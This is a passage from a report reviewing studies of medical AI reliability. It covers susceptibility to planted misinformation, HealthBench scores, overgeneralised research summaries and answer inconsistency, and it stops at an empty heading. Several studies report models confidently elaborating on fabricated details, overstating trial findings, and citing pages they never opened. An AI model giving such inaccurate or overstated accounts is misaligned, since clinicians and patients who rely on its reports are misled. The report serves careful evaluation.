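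In a later and much larger experiment, researchers sent 20 models more than 3.4 million prompts containing medical misinformation, according to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation*. Some of the misinformation came from social media, and some consisted of a single false recommendation inserted into a real hospital discharge note. Eyal Klang of the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, the study's corresponding author, said that a claim's wording affected the models' responses more than its correctness did. If so, a false instruction in the confident style of a hospital note is more dangerous than the same instruction in a forum post.

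In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) put 100 orthodontic questions to five models in May and June 2026: GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3. In 45 of the questions, they planted a false detail, such as a nonexistent bracket brand, measurement index or reference attributed to a real author. Answers that could have changed a patient's treatment made up 26.7% of replies to these questions and 1.8% of replies to the rest. The rate was similar when the false detail was part of an otherwise realistic question (24.8%) and when the whole question was about it (29.0%).

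Part of that gap follows from the coding rules. The most common serious error was describing a fabricated treatment protocol without expressing any doubt, and Allaf and Ozcan could record it only where they had planted something false. They note that their data do not rule out models inventing protocols unprompted.

### Medical assistants in OpenAI's store

Patients may also use these models through products that nobody has checked. OpenAI's GPT Store offers versions of ChatGPT customised by outside developers. Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026), in *Do No Harm?*, identified 6,233 medical ones in January 2026, about 91% of which had no user ratings. They tested 1,500 of the 6,233: the 1,000 most used, 250 from the middle of the usage range and 250 from the bottom.

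Each assistant answered a scenario from MedQA, a collection of medical examination questions, five times. Four automatic measures scored the replies: an LLM judge rated factual accuracy, two measures compared the replies with reference text, and the fourth measured how much the meaning varied across the five attempts. Between 25% and 30% of the assistants scored below 0.8 out of 1 for accuracy. There was almost no correlation (−0.03) between an assistant's accuracy score and its number of conversations.

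Ogundoyin and colleagues also tested ten open medical models released between 2022 and 2024. The most accurate, Galactica, scored 0.65, compared with 0.92 for the store's assistants. This fits the finding that general models outperform medical ones, but here too the medical models were older.

The 25–30% figure is a proportion of assistants, not of answers, and it comes from a very narrow sample of medicine. An assistant that fails one scenario may do well on the next. Measures based on text similarity are weak tests of medical accuracy. "Amlodipine 5 mg" and "amlodipine 50 mg" are almost identical as text, while a correct answer in unusual words can score badly. The judge's ratings are more relevant, but they depend on the judge's medical knowledge.

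### HealthBench and the newest models

HealthBench, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, gives the most recent results for leading general models. Physicians write a list of criteria for each conversation, and an LLM judge determines which the answer meets. An answer gains points for desirable content and loses them for harmful or misleading content. A newer version, HealthBench Professional, applies this approach to the kinds of chat clinicians have with the models.

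*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, lists scores for six models. GPT-6 Astra scored highest (63.4%), followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (60.9%), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (60.5%), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (58.1%) and Claude Opus 5 (56.4%), and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (52.1%). OpenAI adjusted the scores for length so that a model could not score higher just by writing more.

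A model can lose points by leaving out a useful detail as well as by stating something false, and the total score does not separate the two, so a score of 63.4% does not mean that 36.6% of the answers were wrong. The ranking is also uncertain because reported scores for the same model vary. LLM Stats' online leaderboard, *HealthBench Professional*, lists a score of 66.0% for Claude Fable 5 that Anthropic reported itself. That is 5.1 points higher than OpenAI found when it ran the same model, a difference twice as large as GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Fable 5 in OpenAI's list.

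Such gaps can come from settings that readers rarely see. OpenAI used its own GPT-5.4 to grade the Claude models. When Claude Fable 5.1 refused a question, OpenAI substituted an answer from Claude Opus 5, which may partly explain why the newer Fable scored lower than its predecessor. A grading model could give higher scores to models from its own company, though Wu and colleagues found that OpenAI's models still scored highest in NOHARM when Claude and Gemini models graded the answers.

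Patients often use whatever model is free, which may not be the one at the top of a leaderboard. In June, Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* that OpenAI considered its free default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, comparable with its frontier models on the company's own health evaluations. If outside testers confirm this, the top models' scores would be more relevant to the public than before.

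### Why the rates cannot be compared

The failure rates in these studies range from about 3% to about 90%, but they are not measurements of the same thing.

| Test | What counted as a failure | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, 20 models and four tools, 2026 | Potential for severe harm | Case | 2.9% to 24.6% |
| Kim and colleagues, 11 models, 2025 | An error that could alter a decision | Answer | Medians of 23.4% (general) and 48.7% (medical) |
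| Omar and colleagues, six models, 2025 | Elaborating on a fabricated detail | Answer | 66% on average |
| Allaf and Ozcan, five models, 2026 | Any unsupported element | Answer | 89.8% |
| Allaf and Ozcan, the same answers | An error that could change treatment | Answer | 13.0% |
| Ogundoyin and colleagues, 1,500 assistants, 2026 | Accuracy score below 0.8 | Assistant | 25% to 30% |

The two rows from Allaf and Ozcan describe the same 500 answers. Most of the 89.8% comes from references that their software could not verify, including some for which the database request failed. Excluding those failed requests lowers the figure to 74.2%. Counting only errors that could change treatment lowers it to 13.0% and shrinks the differences between models, which ranged from 73% to 100% on the broad measure and from 10% to 16% on the narrow one. Llama 3.3 looked worst on the broad measure largely because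 it gave 10.8 references per answer, almost half of which the software could not find, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 gave 3.0. The two dentists decided for themselves which errors were serious and which were minor, and other reasonable definitions reduce the gap between the broad and narrow rates from sevenfold to about twofold.

A model's error rate depends on the unit in which errors are counted. *RxScribe Bench* (2026), which tests how well models read Indian outpatient prescriptions, reports that GPT-5.6 made 2.95 fabrications per run and that 8.91% of the individual fields it filled in were false. A reader could think the model almost useless from the first figure alone, or nearly ready for use from the second. The difference between error rates per statement and per answer tends to grow as answers get longer. If each statement has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others, an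 answer with five statements has about a 10% chance of containing an error, and one with 50 statements has about a 64% chance.

The mix of questions can change an error rate just as much. False details appeared in 45% of the orthodontic questions. If they had appeared in only 1%, and the models had responded to each type of question in the same way, about 2% of answers would have contained a treatment-changing error instead of 13%. Nobody knows how often real clinical questions contain a false detail, so neither figure can be used to estimate the error rate in a clinic.

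### Why examination scores are a poor guide

Wu and colleagues observe that models have saturated the traditional tests of medical knowledge, with the leading systems all scoring near the maximum. The small differences between their scores cannot explain why one system makes eight times as many potentially severe errors as another.

Examination questions also leave out much of what makes a consultation difficult. They supply the relevant facts, list a few options and have one right answer. A question about the 79-year-old woman with high blood pressure might ask which drug to start, and a model would get full marks for choosing the right one. Her GP also needs to measure her blood pressure standing up, ask about falls, explain what to do if the dizziness gets worse and arrange a follow-up visit. A model that mentions none of this loses no marks in the examination, but it could have several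 omissions in NOHARM. A model also cannot invent a reference in a multiple-choice test, and these tests rarely include a disease that does not exist.

The physicians' audit by Kim and colleagues supports the same conclusion. If most of the remaining errors come from faulty reasoning about a patient's history, a test of stored knowledge will miss many of them. Examination scores still have some use, since a model that fails the examinations is unlikely to give good advice, but a pass is much weaker evidence that its advice will be good.

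### Potential harm and harm to patients

No patient was harmed in these tests, so the results do not measure actual harm. In NOHARM, "severe" means that three physicians thought an error could cause severe harm if someone followed the advice as it stood. Wu and colleagues warn that their rates describe a selected set of cases, not real clinical events. Their judge was strict and often marked an action as omitted when the answer implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without prompting. The cases were outpatient problems that had already puzzled a primary care doctor, so the results may not apply to routine visits or hospital wards.

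These points are good reasons to distrust the absolute rates. They weaken the comparisons between systems much less, because the same judge applied the same rules to all of them. The ranking also barely changed when the researchers penalised long answers, so the best systems did not win just by writing more.

Every model had less potential for severe harm than doing nothing. Delay and missed care also harm patients, as Wu and colleagues point out, but this comparison needs more caution because most patients whose doctor has no AI tool still receive care from that doctor. A fairer comparison is with a generalist using ordinary references, which the team made in a separate randomised study of 101 physicians.

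How much to discount potential harm because a clinician will review the answer depends on the type of error. An orthodontist who reads about an unfamiliar treatment protocol may well look it up and find nothing, but an answer that leaves out a blood test gives her no similar prompt to check. Omissions made up most of the severe errors in NOHARM, so review may remove fewer severe errors than its advocates expect.

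## Comparisons of summaries with the research they summarise

A model's summary of a trial can claim more than the trial showed, even if it contains no invented facts. Benchmarks of medical answers are poor at catching this because most check answers against medical knowledge or expert recommendations, not against the limits of a particular study. Researchers who study overgeneralisation therefore compare summaries with their sources.

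### Ten models and 4,900 summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the texts they summarised. Of these, 4,300 were summaries of abstracts and 600 of full articles. The abstracts came from four leading medical journals (100 from the *Lancet*, the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA* and the *BMJ*) and four journals with a wider scope (100, including some from *Nature* and *Science*). The full articles were 100 clinical studies from the same medical journals, and each study also had a summary in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest that experts write for doctors.

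Two people then marked each source and each summary for three kinds of broad conclusion. A third, who did not know which texts came from models, repeated the work on 100 texts. Their agreement was high (0.79 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect).

| Change | Source | Model's summary |
|---|---|---|
| From a specific group to a whole category | After hip or knee replacement for osteoarthritis, patients on aspirin had more blood clots within 90 days than patients on enoxaparin | Enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin at preventing clots after these operations (LLaMA 3.3) |
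| From past to present tense | Drinking caffeinated coffee did not lead to significantly more premature heartbeats | Coffee does not significantly increase premature heartbeats (ChatGPT-3.5) |
| From description to advice | A procedure on the leg veins was safe and doctors could perform it successfully | The procedure is a safe and effective treatment option (DeepSeek) |

The study counts each of these changes as one overgeneralisation, but they are not equally serious. The coffee summary changes little except the tense, whereas the last summary turns a finding that doctors can perform a procedure into a claim that the procedure works. Shifts to advice are probably the most dangerous kind, but they were the rarest, occurring in 1.5% to 3% of the summaries that the four older models wrote in response to a plain request.

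Peters and Chin-Yee counted a conclusion as an overgeneralisation if it was broader than the source text, even if other evidence would support it. They did not judge whether the broader claims were true.

### Newer models, temperature and requests for accuracy

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries contained one, first when the model was simply asked for a summary and then when it was also told not to introduce inaccuracies.

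| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | Not tested |
| LLaMA 2 | 51 | Not tested |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |

The paper's headline figure, that some models overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, comes from subtracting the 20 abstracts from these counts. The lowest value is DeepSeek's after a plain request (46 − 20), and the highest is LLaMA 3.3's after a request for accuracy (93 − 20). Because these are net figures, a summary that narrowed a broad abstract cancels out one that broadened a narrow abstract. The newer models rarely narrowed an abstract, doing so in 0% to 7% of summaries.

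Newer models mostly did worse than older ones from the same company, though ChatGPT-4.5 was an exception. The best-controlled comparison is between LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.3, because Peters and Chin-Yee ran both in the same way at the same temperature. The count rose from 51 for LLaMA 2 to 89 for LLaMA 3.3. "Newer" here means the models tested in March 2025, and later models have since overtaken all of them.

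Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarising research because its summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. They list ChatGPT-4.5 among the six models that did overgeneralise. But ChatGPT-4.5 produced only one more broad summary than Claude 3.7 Sonnet (41 versus 40), and its *p*-value of 0.047 is above the stricter threshold of 0.025 that they set for this analysis. The evidence of overgeneralisation is strong for the other five models and about equally uncertain for ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

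At a temperature of 0, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. If half the summaries at 0.7 were too broad, about 19% would be too broad at 0. However, most people use these models through a chat window that has no temperature setting.

Asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion (odds ratio 1.90), though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy in a prompt may make it more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one, but they did not test this. They also tried only one wording of the instruction, so the result does not show that careful prompts in general have this effect.

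They suggest that the trend across model generations may arise because the people who rate answers during training prefer confident, widely applicable ones. This explanation resembles the argument that benchmarks reward guessing, and is equally plausible and untested.

### How much broader than expert summaries?

Peters and Chin-Yee compared full-article summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the chatbots' summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* says the chatbots were nearly five times as likely to generalise broadly, which makes the common mistake of reading an odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities.

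The odds are the number of summaries with a broad conclusion divided by the number without one. If 20 of 100 expert summaries had one, the odds would be 20/80, or 0.25. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 4.85 gives about 1.21, which corresponds to 55 of 100 model summaries. The models would then be 2.7 times as likely as the experts to generalise broadly, although their odds would be nearly five times as high. If 50 of 100 expert summaries had a broad conclusion, 83 of 100 model summaries would have one, or 1.7 times as many.

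The overall odds ratio of 4.85 also combines models with very different results. Converting the paper's coefficients gives odds ratios of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo through its programming interface, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. If we again assume that 20 in 100 expert summaries are broad, the corresponding numbers for these models would be 34, 81 and 88. Two-thirds of the 600 model summaries came from the GPT-4 Turbo generation and none came from Claude, so 4.85 is a poor estimate for any one model.

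### How readers interpret generics

The most common change was from a statement about a particular group to a generic, which is a present-tense claim about a whole category that gives no quantity, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". People accept this sentence as true without knowing which patients benefit, how many, or how much. The same wording could describe a drug that helped one patient in two or one in 100.

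Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, tested how different readers interpret research conclusions. They showed 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees. Each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might". Participants rated on five-point scales how widely each conclusion applied and how credible it was. The researchers put the same questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, collecting 50 sets of responses from each.

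Biomedical researchers rated the scope of generic claims about half a point lower than laypeople did. ChatGPT-5 rated it a quarter of a point higher than laypeople, and DeepSeek half a point higher. A researcher can therefore write "statins reduce cardiovascular events" and expect colleagues to supply the limits, while a patient reads it as a claim about nearly everyone. Using the past tense reduced the perceived scope of claims and, if anything, made them very slightly more credible to readers.

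Peters and colleagues also asked which wording best reports a statistically significant, medium-sized effect. Only 6% of human participants chose "XYZ is an effective treatment", whereas ChatGPT-5 chose it 52% of the time. Most people (64%) preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment". DeepSeek also chose this wording in 56% of its responses, even though it had rated generics as the most widely applicable of all. A model's ratings of generics therefore may not reliably predict how it will write.

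### A trial result and its broadened summary

One of the medical abstracts was about dulaglutide, a weekly injection for type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 described the drug in its summary as "an effective and safe treatment option for improving glycaemic control" in young people with the disease.

| Detail | The trial's conclusion | LLaMA 3.3's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Young people with type 2 diabetes, with or without metformin or basal insulin | Young people with type 2 diabetes |
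| Dose | 0.75 or 1.5 mg once a week | None |
| Duration | 26 weeks | None |
| Effect on blood sugar | Better control than with placebo | "Effective" |
| Effect on body mass index | None | Not mentioned |
| Safety | Not mentioned | "Safe" |

Suppose a 16-year-old boy's blood sugar is still too high on 1.5 mg a week. His doctor is considering 3 mg, which some adults take, and his parents hope the drug will also help him lose weight. LLaMA's sentence seems to apply to him, but the trial did not test 3 mg, used no more than 26 weeks of follow-up for this conclusion, and found no effect on body mass index. The doctor might still have good reasons to try the higher dose, but they would have to come from other evidence.

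Neither version gives the size of the improvement. A reader could not tell from "Drug X prevents strokes in people with high blood pressure" how many people the drug helps. In the invented trial of drug X, 3% of people had a stroke instead of 4%. Among 100 people who take the drug for four years, about one avoids a stroke, three have one anyway, and 96 would not have had one in either case.

That trial also cannot show whether the drug would do the 79-year-old woman more good than harm. Her risk of stroke is probably higher than the participants', so she might benefit more than they did, but the harm from a fall could outweigh that benefit.

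### Whether a broader summary is a worse one

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch argues that much of what Peters and Chin-Yee counted as error is what summaries are meant to do. A summary has to drop detail, and readers expect it to explain what a finding means. Their coding detects any departure from the source's wording but cannot separate exaggeration from reasonable inference.

This objection to the coding is sound, and the coffee example supports it. A reader who sees "The results suggest that" before a present-tense claim may well understand that the claim comes from one study. The 26% to 73% range therefore shows how often wording became broader, and the share of summaries that could mislead a doctor is probably smaller. But the need for brevity does not explain the whole result. The expert summaries also had to drop detail, and they were not significantly broader than the articles.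 Writing "was" instead of "is" adds no words, and "in adults aged 50 to 70" adds only six.

Grawitch points out that abstracts are unusually cautious and that authors go further in their discussion sections. But Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of full articles with the articles themselves, and the summaries were still much broader (odds ratio 6.72).

Some evidence also suggests that abstracts are less cautious than discussion sections. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had GPT-OSS 120B, an open OpenAI model, rate how strongly authors stated their main result in different sections of their papers. The discussion made the weakest claim in six of eight journals, including one on health care. MDPI published all eight journals, and the ratings measured the strength of claims rather than their breadth.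 Even so, they are the opposite of what one would expect from Grawitch's argument.

Authors also overgeneralise. Of the 200 abstracts, 108 contained a broad conclusion, and most of these were from outside medicine. This helps explain why the models overgeneralise, since they learned from such writing, but it does not justify it. Peters and Chin-Yee measured the overgeneralisation that models added to the authors' own. A reader may therefore get exaggeration from both the authors and the model, and cannot detect either from the summary.

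The strongest of these objections concerns the human comparison. Specialists write *NEJM Journal Watch* for other doctors, and Peters and Chin-Yee accept that other writers, such as press officers, may exaggerate more. Their result therefore does not show that models are worse than people in general. It is still relevant to a doctor who has replaced an expert digest with a chatbot, but the study did not compare chatbots with the newspaper stories a patient might otherwise read.

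### Models that read only abstracts

Many articles are behind paywalls, so a model may have access only to the abstract. Thelwall warns that it could then repeat the abstract's confident claims without the caveats in the discussion. The study examined the papers rather than summaries of them, so this risk is plausible but not yet demonstrated.

Ha, Favre and Portet (2026), in *MedMeta*, gave seven models only the abstracts of the studies pooled in each of 81 meta-analyses and asked for the overall conclusion. Three LLM judges scored each answer against the published conclusion. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at 3.17 out of 5. This is probably a favourable estimate, because the researchers had kept only meta-analyses whose conclusions a model judged possible to infer from the abstracts. The score also combines all kinds of error, so it doesn't show how many of the models' conclusions were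 too broad.

Ha and colleagues then reversed the findings in every abstract. All seven models wrote coherent conclusions from the false evidence, and their scores fell to about 1. The conclusions were in one sense faithful to their sources, but a specialist who read a set of abstracts that all contradicted established results would suspect that something was wrong.

Some systems read even less than an abstract. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined models that search the web and write long reports with references. In one set of 65 reports, GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna worked mostly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, shorter than most abstracts. When the researchers supplied the full documents and told the models to match their claims to the evidence,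 the share of materially overstated claims fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Neither step alone reduced the share as much. The questions were not clinical, but the same problem would arise with clinical trials, since a model cannot report a limitation it has not read.

### One trial counted twice

A summary of several papers can also overstate how much evidence there is if it treats papers on the same trial as separate trials. Large trials often produce a main paper and then further papers that add useful detail on subgroups, side effects or longer follow-up.

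Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested whether models take into account that several papers can report the same trial. In one case, the model first received evidence from STRIVE, a trial of the migraine-prevention drug erenumab. In one task it had to choose which of two further papers came from an independent trial. One was a later analysis of STRIVE, and the other reported a separate trial, ARISE. In another task, run as a fresh conversation, it received the later STRIVE paper and had to assess the combined evidence.

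GPT-5.5 identified the independent trial in all ten attempts, but in all five attempts at the second task it marked the later STRIVE paper as independent support. The same happened with an asthma drug and a class of drugs for kidney disease. The model did not make this mistake when the added text was an exact copy of the first.

Mistaking two papers from one trial for two independent trials matters because agreement between independent trials is a good reason for confidence. Pooling two trials of equal size that measure the same outcome narrows the confidence interval by about 29%. Pooling two papers from one trial would produce the same apparent gain in precision without adding any patients.

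In two further cases, Krishna and colleagues labelled each paper with its trial and told the models to combine evidence by trial. GPT-5.5's error rate fell from four in five attempts to none, and it still counted the independent trials as separate evidence. Two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, still made the error every time. The test used very few cases, and repeated attempts at one case are not independent evidence. It shows that a capable model can make this error consistently, but not how common the error is in ordinary use.

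### Evidence from newer models

Later studies have tested newer models but used different designs, so none directly replicates Peters and Chin-Yee. In the nearest attempt, an informal one, Grawitch ran Peters and Chin-Yee's three prompts on their own article with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the broad claims did not reliably appear. Grawitch acknowledges that one article is too little to show that the problem has gone away.

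In *Faithful by Design* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised clinical trial records for different audiences, and a single annotator scored 51 pairs of outputs. The worst problem was claims with no basis in the record. The summaries also tended to present results favourably, which can mislead readers even if no sentence generalises beyond the population studied.

Singha Roy and colleagues provide the best evidence that the problem persists in recent models. They had an LLM judge score the main conclusions in each report from 1 (faithful to the evidence) to 5 (fundamentally misleading), and counted 3 or more as a material overstatement. On their largest set of questions, 27% of conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3 or more, as did just over half of those from Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% of those from Gemini Deep Research. The OpenAI models did better than the Claude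 models here, so the 2025 advice to prefer Claude may no longer hold. A human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's findings of material overstatement, so the true rates may be lower.

*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found much less broadening. Fourteen models answered 222 questions from American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes, and had to support each claim with an exact quotation. Of the 7,049 quoted claims, 115 (1.6%) applied to a wider population than the quotation did, and another 293 (4.2%) made a recommendation sound stronger. No model widened the population in more than 4% of its claims.

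The task probably explains much of this difference. A guideline has already turned trial results into general advice and usually specifies whom the advice is for, so a model has less left to generalise. Having to quote the source may also keep the model closer to its wording. Zhang and colleagues gave each faulty claim only one label, and most were labelled "unsupported addition", meaning that the quotation supported only part of the claim. Some of those claims may also have been too broad without being counted as such. A low rate on guideline questions is therefore encouraging for tools that answer from guidelines, but pasting in a new trial and asking for the main finding, as a doctor might, is much closer to the task in which Peters and Chin-Yee found overgeneralisation.

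## Experiments that repeat or reword the same clinical question

To measure how much a model's answers vary, researchers send it the same question many times, or reword the question without changing the medical facts, and count how often the answer changes. Comparing a single summary with its source can show that the summary is too broad, but not whether a second attempt would also be too broad.

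### Why answers change

Random sampling is the most familiar cause of inconsistent answers. At any temperature above zero, a chance word choice early in a reply can decide the whole answer, because the model bases later words on earlier ones. A reply about whether to transfuse an anaemic patient will usually go on to argue for whichever answer, "Yes" or "No", it happens to begin with.

Rounding differences can change a model's answer even at a temperature of zero. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of an addition can affect the total. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Different processors and software versions add up the numbers inside a model in different orders. This usually doesn't change the text, but when two tokens are almost equally likely,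 it can change which one is chosen, and the texts differ from that point on.

Sensitivity to wording is a separate problem, and lowering the temperature does not solve it. A model has no step that reduces a question to its medical meaning. A good model has learned that "I get dizzy when I stand up" and "orthostatic dizziness" call for the same advice, but it can still answer them differently because the first phrase is typical of patients' posts and the second of clinical notes. Irrelevant details, such as a friend's opinion, can also change the answer.

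### Measuring agreement

*A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* (2025) separates repeatability from reproducibility, which means agreement between answers when conditions differ in a way chosen in advance, such as a different user or set-up. It measures both by semantic consistency, which is how similar the answers are in meaning, and internal stability, which is how steady the token-generation process is.

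Token probabilities can reveal variation that a few repeated answers miss. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of recommending amlodipine and a 10% chance of recommending indapamide. There is a 59% chance that five runs will all name amlodipine, and a tester who sees only these answers will think the model always gives the same one. The token probabilities would show the 10% chance of indapamide immediately, but a doctor using a chat window does not normally see them.

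The framework's developers tested it on US medical licensing questions and on real cases from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, which investigates illnesses that other doctors could not explain. Answers varied less on the rare-disease cases than on the licensing questions, perhaps because a detailed and unusual history leaves the model fewer plausible responses. Neither repeatability nor reproducibility correlated with diagnostic accuracy.

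Most experiments use simpler counts, and the same model can look steady or erratic depending on which count is used. Suppose a model recommends drug A in 70% of runs, B in 20% and C in 10%. The chance that two runs both recommend A is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. The chance is 4% for B and 1% for C, so two runs agree 54% of the time.

| Measure | Result for this model |
|---|---|
| Share of runs that give the most common answer | 70% |
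| Chance that two runs agree | 54% |
| Chance that two runs differ (the Gini–Simpson index) | 46% |
| Chance that ten runs all agree | 3% |

These experiments also need a way to decide whether two answers are the same. *Assessing the reliability of AI-generated responses to patient-oriented lung cancer questions* put 79 questions to each platform five times and had two experts judge whether all five replies would leave a patient with the same understanding. This method suits clinical use better than comparing the text, which would penalise harmless rephrasing and could miss a changed dose.

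### Difficult decisions in hospital

Landon, Savage and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested six models on inpatient decisions for which guidelines give little direction and doctors are known to differ (*Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, 2025). They wrote four short vignettes, each ending in a yes-or-no question, and put each one to every model five times, starting a new conversation each time. They ran the tests in March and April 2025 on the public websites of GPT-4o, GPT-o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenEvidence.

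| Decision | Majority answers of the six models | Consistency within a model |
|---|---|---|
| Transfuse a man with heart failure whose haemoglobin is 6.9, just below the usual threshold of 7 | 4 yes, 2 no | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| Restart a blood thinner two days after treatment for a bleeding ulcer | 3 yes, 3 no | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| Send a man with pneumonia home despite a slightly worse kidney test | 3 yes, 3 no | 0.8 to 1.0 |
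| Give a short-acting blood thinner while the usual one is paused for a procedure | 1 yes, 5 no | 0.6 to 1.0 |

Consistency here is the share of a model's five runs that gave its most common answer. At least three of five yes-or-no answers must match, so the lowest possible score is 0.6. Random answers would average about 0.69. Of the 24 pairings of a model with a case, 12 produced five matching answers, six split four to one, and six split three to two. Grok 3 averaged 0.65, no better than chance, while OpenEvidence never changed its answer within a case.

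Five runs per case are too few to rank the models reliably, and newer versions have replaced most of them. But the study does show that a doctor who asks the same tool twice could get opposite advice about a transfusion.

### A hundred requests for an antibiotic

Russo (2026), in *Reproducibility of AI-generated antibiotic recommendations in standardised clinical scenarios*, used far more repetitions, submitting 12 infection cases 100 times each to the ChatGPT-5.2 and OpenEvidence websites at default settings. Three infectious disease specialists then marked the answers without knowing which tool had produced them.

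| Result | ChatGPT-5.2 | OpenEvidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with the same antibiotic in all 100 runs | 5 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Correct antibiotic | 35.7% | 54.8% |
| Correct antibiotic and length of treatment | 19.0% | 33.4% |

In the most variable cases, two answers had an 81% chance of naming different treatments, almost the same as if each had been picked at random from five antibiotics (80%). A hospital that chose between the two tools on repeatability alone would have picked the less accurate one.

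The 100 runs per case give a precise measure of how much the answers vary, but all 2,400 answers come from the same 12 cases, and a different 12 could change the accuracy ranking. OpenEvidence was the most consistent tool in the Pennsylvania study but the less consistent of the two here. The tasks may explain this, since a yes-or-no question leaves less room for variation than an open choice of drug. The product may also have changed in the months between the studies.

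### Small models, new wording and different computers

Hospitals with poor internet access or strict privacy rules may prefer small models that run on their own computers. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, asked open models the same multiple-choice questions ten times, some of them from the medical collection MedQA. Small models, with 2 to 10 billion parameters, typically answered between 50% and 85% of the questions consistently. Models of 50 to 80 billion parameters appeared much more consistent. Similarly, in the older study *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models*, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 recommended the same treatment for the same heart patient over ten runs, while smaller models such as BioGPT contradicted themselves. Every model in that study also hallucinated.

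Hariprasad (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Large Language Models*, put 600 questions to five small models in five styles: the original text, formal clinical language, plain language, a bare question, and a version that told the model to answer as a practising physician. Hariprasad set the temperature to zero to isolate the effect of wording. On MedQA, Gemma 2 gave the same answer in all five styles for 63.5% of questions, and Phi-3 Mini for 19.5%.

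Telling Phi-3 Mini to act as a physician cut its MedQA accuracy from 48.0% with the question alone to 26.5%. Hariprasad concludes that such role-play lowered accuracy for every model on every dataset, but in the paper's own results, Llama 3.2 did best on questions about research abstracts when told to act as a physician (65.0%). The safer conclusion is that the effect of a phrase depends on the model, and testers have to measure it. The models could write only ten tokens per answer, so none could work through a case first.

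*Measuring Stability Beyond Accuracy in Small Open-Source Medical Large Language Models* (D'Amario, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of wording and computing differences on answers to 91 questions about hormone disorders in children. At temperature zero, the three strongest models that could answer both versions chose the same option on 52% to 70% of questions after minor changes to the wording. Removing the letters A to E from the options had a larger effect, lowering agreement to between 35% and 51% for the four strongest models.

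They then gave those four models identical questions on two computers, again at temperature zero. The computers had different graphics processors and different versions of CUDA, the software that lets programs use Nvidia processors. Each model chose the same option on both computers for only 45% to 75% of questions. Because both the processor and the software differed, the experiment cannot show which was responsible.

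An ordinary accuracy test would not have shown almost any of these changes. The strongest model, HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, changed its answer to about 36 of the 91 questions when run on the second computer, but it answered only four more correctly. Some answers went from right to wrong, others from wrong to right, and others from one wrong option to another.

These models answered only about a third of the questions correctly, so they probably had many near ties between answers, which rounding errors could decide. A stronger model should be less sensitive to rounding errors, though the experiment did not include one. Wording still affects stronger models, since every system in NOHARM scored worse on the altered cases, even if repetition alone accounts for part of that decline.

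### The ChatGPT Health triage test

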